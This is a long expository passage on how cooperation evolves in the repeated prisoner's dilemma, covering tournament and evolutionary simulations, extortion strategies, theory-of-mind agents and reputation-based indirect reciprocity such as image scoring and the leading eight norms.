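Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. Each simulated player based its move on the previous three rounds. A round can turn out in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives a move for each history. Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. Each strategy was a "chromosome" of 70 letters, which allows about 10²¹ strategies.

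The program began with 20 random strings. Those that scored well had more offspring. Each offspring combined parts of two parents' strings and sometimes carried a random change. The simulation ran for 50 generations.

In one experiment the players faced eight programs from the second tournament instead of each other. Axelrod had chosen these programs because scores against them predicted a strategy's score against the whole field. In most of the 40 runs, the population evolved strategies very like Tit for Tat, which made the same choice as it 95 per cent of the time. No one had programmed the strategies to retaliate or to resume cooperation after a conflict.

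In 11 of the runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat by not being nice. It defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the partner's reaction to decide what to do next. It then established mutual cooperation with most of the eight partners but kept exploiting one that tolerated defection. None of the human entrants had managed this. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, because they had adapted to eight opponents that never changed. In an ecological run, their victim would become rare, as Harrington's victims did.

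A second experiment comes much closer to the question of how cooperation starts. The 20 players in each generation played against each other, so their environment evolved along with them. Axelrod ran it ten times. Cooperation declined at first, because few of the random strategies responded to what their partners did, and the best reply to an unresponsive partner is to defect. The trend reversed after 10 to 20 generations. Some players had evolved a tendency to return cooperation, and they did very well with each other without losing much to defectors. Cooperation and average scores rose together from then on.

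The proofs predict this sequence, and it came about without a designer. But the small population made it easier. Suppose that 18 of the 20 players always defect and two play Tit for Tat, in games of 151 rounds. Each Tit for Tat player scores 453 with the other and 150 with each defector, for a total of 3,153. Each defector scores 2,877. A single Tit for Tat player would have scored 2,850, against 2,873 for each defector. In a population this small, two reciprocators are enough of a cluster to do better than the defectors without seeking each other out.

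### Strict reciprocators first, forgiving ones later

Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund ran a different kind of simulation in the early 1990s, with many more strategies and with players who could make errors. They filled a population with 100 random strategies, some more forgiving than others, and let the successful ones multiply. They hoped Generous Tit for Tat would take over.

At first it did. Then, as the two men recounted in Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, they found that Nowak's home-made random number generator was faulty and had been producing some strategies, including Tit for Tat, too often. With a proper generator, the population repeatedly went to Always Defect. About two weeks later they discovered that cooperation took over instead if Tit for Tat made up about 1 per cent of the population at the start.

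For about 100 generations, defectors flourished by exploiting players who forgave too readily, and Tit for Tat came close to extinction. Once few of those forgiving players were left, the defectors mostly met each other and scored badly. Tit for Tat then spread because it lost little to defectors and scored well against other Tit for Tat players. By about the 300th generation, Generous Tit for Tat had replaced it.

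With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the generous strategy does best by forgiving one defection in three. A partner who defects once gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. Retaliation two-thirds of the time makes the expected loss 2 points, which cancels the gain. Any more forgiveness would make defection profitable.

In a long game against Always Defect, this generous player averages 0.67 points a round, while defectors earn 1 from each other and 2.33 from the generous player. Under random mixing, generous players therefore outscore defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population. Tit for Tat loses only the first round to each defector, so in long games it can outscore defectors with a very small share of the population. Once defectors are rare, forgiveness becomes an advantage because players make errors. Grim (1996), in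 *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise drew the lesson that Tit for Tat is not the final winner in a world with errors.

The faulty generator makes this result more instructive because selection worked the same way with both generators and only the supply of strict reciprocators differed. The simulation was ecological in Axelrod's sense, meaning that no new strategies appeared after the start, so selection could not create Tit for Tat or something close to it if it was missing from the first 100.

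In Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), mutation supplied new strategies, and players could respond to their own last move as well as their partner's. Win-stay lose-shift unexpectedly won. It recovers from mistakes, as Generous Tit for Tat does, but it also exploits unconditional cooperators, which protects cooperation.

A win-stay lose-shift player that defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 points, counts this as a success and keeps defecting until another error makes it stop. If errors are rare and equally common on both sides, the player exploits the cooperator in about half their rounds. The unconditional cooperator averages only 1.5 points a round, while win-stay lose-shift players earn nearly 3 from each other. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't become common enough to leave the population open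 to defectors.

With Axelrod's payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is barely protected against defectors. A defector facing it alternately earns 5 and 1, averaging 3 points a round, the same as win-stay lose-shift players earn with each other. At w = 0.9 the defector earns 31 points to their 30, because it begins with a 5. A small change to the strategy removes this advantage in long games. If the player returns to cooperation only nine times in ten after mutual defection, a defector averages about 2.9 points a round. Win-stay lose-shift illustrates Brembs's conclusion, from a review of the first fifteen years of this research, that changing almost any parameter of the game changes the outcome.

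Win-stay lose-shift also could not have started cooperation by itself, since it needs a far larger cluster to invade than Tit for Tat does. In both sets of simulations, the strategies that maintained cooperation well were poor at starting it.

### Why cooperation rises and collapses

Sigmund did not expect the reign of Generous Tit for Tat to last. As he told Discover, evolution stops there only if the set of possible strategies is limited. When mutation keeps introducing strategies, a population can go round in a cycle:

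1. Almost everyone defects, and a few strict reciprocators gain a foothold.
2. Reciprocators spread, and defectors become rare.
3. Errors now cost more than defectors do, so more forgiving strategies replace strict ones.
4. With hardly any defectors left to punish, unconditional cooperators do as well as anyone and become common.
5. Defectors reappear, exploit them and spread.

Cooperation collapses more easily when players are forgiving. In long games, a defector averages 2.33 points a round against a Generous Tit for Tat player and 5 against an unconditional cooperator, while cooperative players earn 3 from each other. A defector can therefore invade a Generous Tit for Tat population once more than a quarter of the players are unconditional cooperators. With strict Tit for Tat, the threshold would be half.

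If enough reciprocators survive the invasion, they can outscore the defectors again once the easy victims have gone. Otherwise, cooperation can't recover until mutation brings strict reciprocators back and enough of them meet. García and van Veelen proved that no strategy is permanently safe from invasion, so it is more useful to ask how much of the time a population cooperates than which strategy finally wins.

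Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak found in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) that intermediate mutation rates help cooperation. This is surprising because one might expect frequent mutation to harm cooperation by constantly supplying new exploiters. They ran extensive simulations with three sets of strategies, in which players responded only to the partner's last move, to both players' last moves, or to the last two rounds. In each case, a moderate mutation rate produced high levels of cooperation under conditions where it would otherwise be unlikely, even when the benefit of cooperating was only slightly larger than its cost.

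Diversity explains this result. If mutations are very rare, a population of defectors is nearly uniform, and a newcomer has nobody to cooperate with. More frequent mutation maintains a variety of strategies, some of which return cooperation, so unconditional defection is no longer the best reply to the mixture. Cooperative populations remained stable at the same mutation rates. The 1 per cent of Tit for Tat players that Nowak and Sigmund added by hand had a similar effect, but here mutation continually supplied strategies that return cooperation.

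### Winning by collusion

A strategy that scores well in a tournament would not always succeed under selection. In 2004 a team from the University of Southampton beat Tit for Tat in a new prisoner's dilemma competition by entering a group of programs that worked together. Each program opened with a known sequence of five to ten moves, which allowed them to recognise one another. When two of them met, one then cooperated in every round while the other defected and collected the highest possible payoff. They defected against any program that did not play the sequence.

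With Axelrod's payoffs, such a pair earns a combined 5 points a round, whereas two ordinary cooperators earn 6. The trick lowers the group's total and concentrates it in a few entries. This helps only because a tournament rewards the highest individual score.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that selection would soon break up the arrangement. The programs that sacrifice themselves get nothing in return. A mutant that recognised the signal but defected against the exploiters, and played Tit for Tat with everyone else, would outscore the self-sacrificing programs and replace them. The exploiters would then lose their source of points. Shalizi allows one exception, when the two kinds of player are close relatives, like the sterile workers and the queen in an insect colony. But helping a relative also helps copies of one's own genes, so the payoffs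 are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma.

The objection applies only to the sacrifice, not to the recognition. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, training produced strategies that identified copies of themselves by their opening moves, though nobody had programmed them to. Players who use such a signal to cooperate on equal terms both gain, and they can direct their cooperation at their own kind.

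### When everyone knows the last round

Games in Axelrod's first tournament had a known length, but defections at the end made little difference to the scores. Such defections can matter much more when selection acts on small differences for hundreds of generations. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, held a tournament in which every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, with payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and 0. The organiser then let the strategies multiply according to their scores, without mutation.

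Of the 22 strategies, 15 cooperated with any cooperative partner until near the end of each game. All 15 survived the first 100 generations, and the other seven died out. The winner was a version of Tit for Tat that always defected in the last two rounds.

In a larger and longer run with further entries, three strategies remained by the 600th generation. Two of them began defecting in round 99 and together made up most of the population. The third began defecting in round 98, and by the thousandth generation it made up more than two-thirds. When it met one of the others, both cooperated for 97 rounds and earned 388 points each. In round 98 the third strategy defected and earned 7 points while its partner earned none. Each then earned 1 point in each of the last two rounds, for final scores of 397 and 390.

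Selection had thus produced the same result as one step of the backward induction that game theorists attribute to rational players, although none of the programs reasoned about the end of the game. Scores fell slightly, since the winners earned 391 points with each other, whereas players who waited until round 99 to defect had earned 394. A strategy that began defecting in round 97 would have scored 394 against the winners and could have invaded in turn, but none remained in the population and no mutation could produce one.

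## Models of agents with memory, foresight and insight into others

In the forum tournament where every game had a known last round, early defection took hundreds of generations to become common. An agent with foresight could have worked out before its first move that defecting early was advantageous. Foresight can also give an agent a reason to cooperate if nobody knows when the game will end and the partner responds to what the agent does.

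### Looking ahead

The earlier comparison between cooperating with a grim trigger player and betraying it works for any payoffs. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting the terms in w gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The same w is needed for selection to protect a grim trigger population, but an agent with foresight can also react when w changes. If w drops from 0.9 to 0.4 because the partner may soon leave, the agent expects 5.67 points from defecting and 5 from cooperating, so it defects. A Tit for Tat player would keep cooperating.

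Foresight can support many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium when w is high enough, as long as each player averages more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose one player always cooperates, the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both will defect for ever if either departs from this pattern. The first player averages 1.5 points a round and the second averages 4. Yet at any w above about 0.84, the first player still does better by continuing to cooperate than by defecting, because defecting leads to permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round.

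Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every w, for the same reason that no lone newcomer can invade a population of defectors. Two agents with perfect foresight who expect each other to defect will both defect, confirming their expectations. Foresight therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Stewart and Plotkin (2016) make a similar point about evolution in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*. Since the folk theorem guarantees that strategies that can sustain cooperation exist, they argue that it is more useful to ask how often mutation produces them and how long they last.

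When both players know which round is the last, mutual defection from the start is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. This follows from backward induction, but the argument holds only if each player is certain that the other will follow it. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance that one player simply plays Tit for Tat can restore cooperation for most of a long game.

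A simplified case with grim trigger shows why. Suppose an agent thinks its partner has a 1 per cent chance of playing grim trigger and a 99 per cent chance of always defecting. With N rounds left, cooperating until betrayed earns 3N against a grim trigger player, whereas defecting throughout earns N + 4. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating until betrayed earns 1 point less than defecting throughout. Cooperating first therefore has the higher expected payoff when 0.01 × (2N − 4) > 0.99, which means when 52 or more rounds are left.

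A rational partner can take advantage of this doubt. Defecting early would reveal that it isn't a grim trigger player, and both players would then defect until the end. As long as it cooperates, the agent can't rule out grim trigger and has a reason to keep cooperating. The partner therefore does better by imitating a grim trigger player until near the end, which makes early cooperation safer for the agent too. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs and the strength of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. The kind of doubt also matters, since suspecting the partner of being a committed defector gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

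### Remembering more

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer memory gains a player nothing against an opponent with a fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round, if the game goes on indefinitely. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

Suppose an agent bases its moves on the last thousand rounds, while its opponent remembers only the last one. After mutual cooperation, the agent cooperates in some histories and defects in others, averaging 80 per cent cooperation. The opponent treats all these histories alike, so if the agent ignored them and cooperated at random with a probability of 80 per cent after mutual cooperation, both players' average scores would not change. The same substitution works for the other three outcomes of a round, so some one-round strategy always does exactly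 as well against this opponent as the thousand-round strategy.

The theorem leaves open what happens when both players have longer memories. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) found in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* that longer memories can make cooperation much easier to sustain. They looked for strategies that keep cooperating with a cooperative partner, recover from errors and retaliate against defection. The strategies that meet their versions of these requirements all follow the same rule, under which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift.

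With k = 2, an accidental defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection. The players' moves have then matched for two rounds, so both return to cooperation. In the donation game, a deliberate defector saves the cost c once but loses b − c in each of the k rounds of punishment. Defection therefore doesn't pay if k(b − c) ≥ c, or

b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

The benefit must be at least twice the cost when players consider one round, 1.5 times when they consider two and 1.1 times when they consider ten. The extra memory also helps with Axelrod's payoffs. Always Defect averages 3 points a round against win-stay lose-shift but 2.33 against the two-round version, where it earns 5, 1 and 1 in turn.

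Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic two-round strategies, with errors in 1 per cent of moves. Eleven were cooperative equilibria, each equivalent to the one-round rule, the two-round rule or a delayed version of the one-round rule. Fifteen others, including Always Defect, were equilibria of mutual defection, so mutual defection remains possible with longer memory, as it does with foresight. But when the researchers started populations of 100 with unconditional defectors and let random mutants appear, cooperation rose sharply with two-round memory once b/c exceeded 1.5, whereas with one-round memory it became substantial only above 2.

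Stewart and Plotkin explain that longer memory helps cooperation by increasing the number of cooperative strategies that can resist invasion. It lets cooperators punish rare defections more effectively, but does much less to help defectors keep cooperators out, because defectors withhold cooperation anyway. A random mutation is therefore more likely to produce a strategy that can maintain cooperation.

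They also let memory length evolve, starting from one round, in populations of ten where a contribution of 1 produced a total benefit of 1.2. When individuals played in pairs, defectors dominated at first, but memories grew longer and cooperators replaced them. When all ten played a single game together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection remained dominant. In a group of n players, a contributor gets back 1.2/n, so the temptation to keep the contribution grows with group size, and punishing one defector becomes harder. In pairs, some extra memory evolved even when it carried a penalty.

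A cooperative strategy with a long memory can be simple. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who count their partner's defections over the last n rounds. In the donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b, such players can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium if each remembered defection lowers their probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). If the benefit is three times the cost and the player remembers three rounds, the probability of cooperating must be no higher than 89 per cent after one defection, 78 after two and 67 after three. With n = 1, a player who cooperates at the upper limit is playing Generous Tit for Tat.

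In their simulations, too, longer memory increased cooperation, but much less when players could only count defections, so knowing when each defection happened seems to matter. Hilbe and colleagues found the same, and suggest that knowing the timing helps like-minded players coordinate their return to cooperation.

In these studies both partners usually have equally long memories. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, paired players with different memories. Each player occasionally tried a random strategy of the kind its memory allowed and tended to keep it if it earned more. Some players remembered both moves of the last round, and others remembered only the partner's. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the player choosing the row earned these averages:

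| | Partner remembers both moves | Partner remembers one move |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers both moves** | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| **Remembers one move** | 0.142 | 0.114 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by remembering less, however much the partner remembers, although both would do better if both remembered more. Schmid and colleagues attribute the advantage of remembering less to how the players learn. When cooperation is costly and hard to achieve, a player who remembers less has fewer strategies to explore and finds one that defects sooner. At a cost of 0.2 the dilemma disappears, because a player whose partner remembers both moves then does best by remembering both too.

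Agents also use memory when they decide whose strategy to copy. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) point out that many models inconsistently let players remember only one round during play but assume they know every past payoff when they compare strategies. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for reciprocity. According to Innovations Report's piece of the same title, a record of two or three past outcomes can be enough to sustain it.

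### Extortion

Press and Dyson proved their theorem about memory while studying a more surprising kind of one-round strategy. An extortioner can make sure that, in the long run, its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain, whatever the partner does. For a multiple of three, the relation is

(extortioner's average − 1) = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after mutual defection. These are its results against three unconditional partners:

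| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The probabilities come from the quantity (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1), which equals −4, −13, 7 and 0 for the four outcomes of a round, in the order used above. The extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round is 1/26 of this quantity, plus 1 if it has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13.

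In a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. The changes must therefore average zero, and so must the numbers that determine them, which gives the extortioner the relation it wants between the two players' scores. Press and Dyson call such strategies zero-determinant because they found them by setting a determinant in the payoff formula to zero. Tit for Tat is a special case with a multiple of one, so it ensures equal scores. Other strategies of this type can fix the partner's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, although no player can fix its own.

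An adaptive partner, one that keeps whatever changes raise its own score, gives in to extortion. Each step towards cooperation raises its score a little and the extortioner's by more. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortioner whose gain over the mutual-defection score was set at five times its partner's. In every run the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round while the extortioner scored 3.94.

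A partner with theory of mind can recognise that the extortioner might change its strategy if extortion stopped working. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The partner can defect in the hope of a better offer, though this lowers both players' payoffs. But if the extortioner has committed to a fixed strategy and stopped watching, the partner gains nothing by resisting, however well it understands the situation.

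Extortion is much less successful under selection, because extortioners eventually meet each other. Two extortioners can't each gain three times as much as the other unless both gain nothing, so they average 1 point a round. An unconditional cooperator averages 1.91 against an extortioner and can therefore invade a population of them. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones.

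Extortioners could help cooperation start. In a population of defectors playing long games, extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can spread by drift. Once they make up more than about 52 per cent of the population, a lone unconditional cooperator outscores the average defector or extortioner.

Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) that, over the long term, evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies, which cooperate fully with each other and accept the larger share of the loss when a partner doesn't fully cooperate. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never play each other. Their example is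 a host species exploiting the microbes that live inside it.

### Inferring a partner's motives

Press and Dyson did not model how a player with theory of mind would form its beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully and values each other player's payoff in proportion to its belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

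U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × B_ij.

Here U_i is the value that agent i places on an action, R_i and R_j are the payoffs to itself and to player j, and B_ij is its belief, between 0 and 1, that j is of its own type. In a donation game, the agent therefore cooperates when B_ij × b > c, or B_ij > c/b. If giving lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, it gives when it believes the other is more than one-third likely to be a Reciprocator.

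Before meeting anyone, the agent puts this chance at one half. It divides the other half equally among the other types in the simulation, which in the simplest version are Selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally. After each observed move, it multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have made that move, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If Bob is a Reciprocator and players make the wrong move 2.5 per cent of the time, this rule gives Bob the following beliefs about Alice after her first move:

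| Bob's earlier move | Alice's move | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| None | Keeps | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Kept | Gives | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Kept | Keeps | 66% | 33% | 1% |

When Alice keeps her money without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. When she keeps it after Bob has refused to give, he becomes more confident in her, because a Reciprocator would also have refused. Tit for Tat would defect next in both cases.

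To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob has to know what she believed about him, which depends on what she thought he believed about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that players who saw the same events know that they did. Bob works out what an outsider would conclude from the events he and Alice both saw, and assumes Alice believes the same. He needs only one set of beliefs for each group of players who observed the same things. If all meetings are private or all are public, the number of sets grows in proportion to the population. In the worst case, where different subsets of players see different meetings, the number doubles with each added player.

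In the main simulations, populations of ten players faced a new decision every time, with varying costs, benefits and numbers of options. The giver of a gift lost 1 point on average, and the receiver gained about 5 points more than the giver lost. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair made fewer than three decisions together, and Reciprocators were from three upwards. With nine decisions per pair, Reciprocators outcompeted Selfish players as long as the action error rate was below 0.3.

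The same agent can also use reputation without any change to its design, because watching others gives it the same kind of evidence as its own interactions. When players never met the same partner twice, Reciprocators prevailed if enough meetings were visible to everyone. They also learned to recognise Altruistic players faster than in private repeated games, because they could see those players giving to others already known to be selfish. The rule that refusing to help a selfish player is acceptable follows from working out what a Reciprocator would have done, and was not programmed into the agents.

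Perception errors were much more damaging than action errors. When every meeting was visible, cooperation survived action error rates above 0.20, but Selfish players took over once perception errors reached 0.075. This is a weakness of the shortcut through common knowledge. If Carol sees Alice give but mistakes it for a refusal, she withholds help from Alice, and everyone who saw the gift correctly has reason to think that Carol is selfish. The agents still assume they all saw the same thing, so one mistake can lead to others.

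Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran separate simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the Reciprocator competed in populations of 100 against Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, win-stay lose-shift, an extortioner and several other fixed strategies. The Reciprocator was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. The cooperative fixed strategies failed once errors exceeded 10 per cent, while the Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many. The more certain it is about a partner, the more readily it treats a single defection as an accident. Always Defect still won when games were very short and cooperation brought little benefit.

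Some of this success comes from assumptions built into the agent, such as its optimistic starting belief. If two Reciprocators each began with only a one-in-ten belief that the other shared their type, both would refuse to give up 1 so that the other could gain 3. A Selfish player would refuse too, so neither would learn enough to change its mind. The researchers report that their results hold for other starting values. The varied games probably help, since the giver loses nothing in more than a third of the options, and even a very doubtful Reciprocator will give when it loses nothing. Still, the starting belief did not evolve in these simulations. It also does not remove the difficulty that a lone Tit for Tat player faces, because a single Reciprocator among selfish players also loses the first time it gives something up.

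The agent also starts with a complete list of the types it might meet, and none of them is a selfish player with foresight. The Selfish player takes the best payoff available in the current decision and never cooperates to gain later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That may hold for short-sighted players, but in the model of Kreps and colleagues a rational player imitates a cooperative type for most of the game and defects near the end. The simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't test whether the Reciprocator could withstand this strategy.

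Because the Reciprocator favours its own kind, it stops valuing a partner's payoff and making costly gifts once it is sure that the partner is Altruistic. This prevents the drift towards unconditional cooperation that ended many cooperative periods in earlier simulations. But the same rule would make it defect against a partner it had firmly identified as a Tit for Tat player, even though the two could have kept cooperating.

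The preference also makes it harder to tell how much of the agent's success is due to theory of mind. Among the 164 strategies covered in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, the self-recognising ones resisted invasion best, although they inferred nothing about motives. The Reciprocator has a similar advantage, since it can recognise its own type. A fairer test of insight into others would include several kinds of conditional cooperator, each able to recognise the others as worth cooperating with.

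## Models of reputation: judging agents by how they treat third parties

If two agents meet only once, the victim of a defection cannot retaliate. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that if no pair meets twice and nobody else learns what happened, the only equilibrium for self-interested agents is that everyone always defects, even if the game never ends. They count only equilibria that don't rest on empty threats.

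Cooperation between such agents must therefore depend on indirect reciprocity. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money, because an agent can earn a good reputation with one partner and use it with another.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who met in random pairs. One player in each pair, the donor, could give up 0.1 units of payoff to give the other, the recipient, 1 unit. Donors gained a point of image score for helping and lost a point for refusing. Each player had a threshold and helped anyone whose score was at least that high. Everyone began each generation with a score of zero and had only 2.5 interactions on average, so direct reciprocity could play no part. Thresholds were random at the start, but by generation 166 every player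 had a threshold of zero, which meant they helped strangers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

In a simpler version of the model, a player has a good score if it helped the last time it was a donor, and a bad score if it refused. Discriminators help recipients with good scores and refuse those with bad ones. They know a recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assume it is good.

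Suppose that helping takes c = 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient b = 3, and that everyone else is a discriminator. A donor who refuses saves 1 point but has a bad score until its next turn as a donor. In a long game, it can expect one turn as a recipient before then, and with probability q the donor it meets knows its score and refuses. The expected loss is 3q, so helping is better when q is greater than 1/3, which matches Nowak's condition that q exceed c/b.

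In a short game the next turn may never come. If w is the probability of another round, the expected number of turns as a recipient before the next turn as a donor is w/(2 − w), and helping pays when

bq × w/(2 − w) > c.

This is equivalent to Nowak and Sigmund's condition that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). If only a share x of the population discriminates, the expected loss from refusing shrinks in proportion, so x must exceed c(2 − w)/(bqw).

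| Chance of knowing a partner's score (q) | Average rounds that must be exceeded if everyone else discriminates | Share of discriminators that must be exceeded with ten rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 11 | No share is enough |
| 1/3 or less | No number is enough | No share is enough |

Judging by the last column, image scoring would have difficulty starting cooperation among defectors. With the same costs and benefits, Tit for Tat needs to make up only about 6 per cent of a randomly mixing population to spread among defectors when each pair plays ten rounds. Nowak and Sigmund's simulation avoided the problem because about half of its random starting strategies already helped strangers.

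Larger populations also make it harder to know a partner's score. In a version where about ten bystanders saw each interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100, even though each player had the same number of interactions in all three.

Image scoring also requires foresight. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the condition as γq > c/b, where γ is the weight agents give to future payoffs. If b is three times c, agents with a γ of 0.9 need to know the reputations of more than about 37 per cent of their partners, and agents with a γ of 0.5 need to know more than two-thirds.

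When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their model, they found endless cycles of cooperation and defection like those in direct reciprocity. Surprisingly, cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, because unconditional cooperators then had less time to drift up to numbers that would let defectors take over.

### Why punishing is costly

An image score records whether a donor helped, but not whom it refused. A discriminator therefore gets a bad score for refusing to help a defector, and then loses the help of other discriminators.

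A small share of defectors can damage the reputations of many discriminators. Suppose that a tenth of the population always defects, the rest are discriminators who all start with good scores, and everyone knows everyone's score. By the equations of the simpler model, only about 40 per cent of the discriminators still have good scores after 20 rounds, whereas all of them would if there were no defectors.

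Discriminators also have no selfish reason to discriminate. With b = 3, c = 1 and full information, a donor who helps a known defector loses 1 point and can expect to gain 3 from its good score. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued similarly that using image scoring would not be in an individual's interest. A selfish donor would consider only its own score. If everyone did this, defectors would receive as much help as anyone else. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of such strategies, players helped less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

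Errors make matters worse. *A tale of two defectors* showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make mistakes.

One way around the dilemma is to let donors choose whom to help. In the model from *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), donors could give to anyone in their group or to nobody, and cooperation was almost complete. A donor who can pass over a defector and help someone else never has to damage its own score, but this doesn't help an agent that can't choose whom it deals with.

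### Standing and the leading eight

The other solution is to judge a refusal by the recipient's reputation. Under a standing rule, a donor in good standing loses it by refusing a good recipient, but not by refusing a bad one. *A tale of two defectors* found that cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable even with errors. However, observers have to know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action.

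In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. In their model, each player's reputation is either good or bad. An assessment rule sets the donor's new reputation for each combination of its old reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. There are eight combinations and so 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule determines whether the donor helps, given both players' reputations, and there are 16 action rules. Eight of the 4,096 pairs, known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and resisted invasion whenever the recipient gained more from help (b) than the donor lost by giving it (c).

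According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, the eight have four principles in common:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors can become good again by helping a good recipient.

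The leading eight norms differ over whether a good donor should lose its reputation for helping a bad recipient, and over how two bad players should treat each other. A good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad under stern judging but stays good under simple standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged from a model of competing groups.

Suppose that Ann, who has a good reputation, meets Dan, a known defector. Ben, who also has a good reputation, meets Ann afterwards.

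| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's reputation if she helps Dan** | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Ann's reputation if she refuses Dan** | Bad | Good | Good |
| **What Ben does if Ann refused Dan** | Refuses her and becomes bad | Helps her and stays good | Helps her and stays good |

Glynatsi and colleagues calculated that under simple standing and stern judging, a good reputation is worth exactly b in the long run. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann saves 1 point by refusing Dan, and under either rule she keeps a reputation worth 3. If she helped him, she would lose 1 point under simple standing and 4 under stern judging. Image scoring would reward her for helping him.

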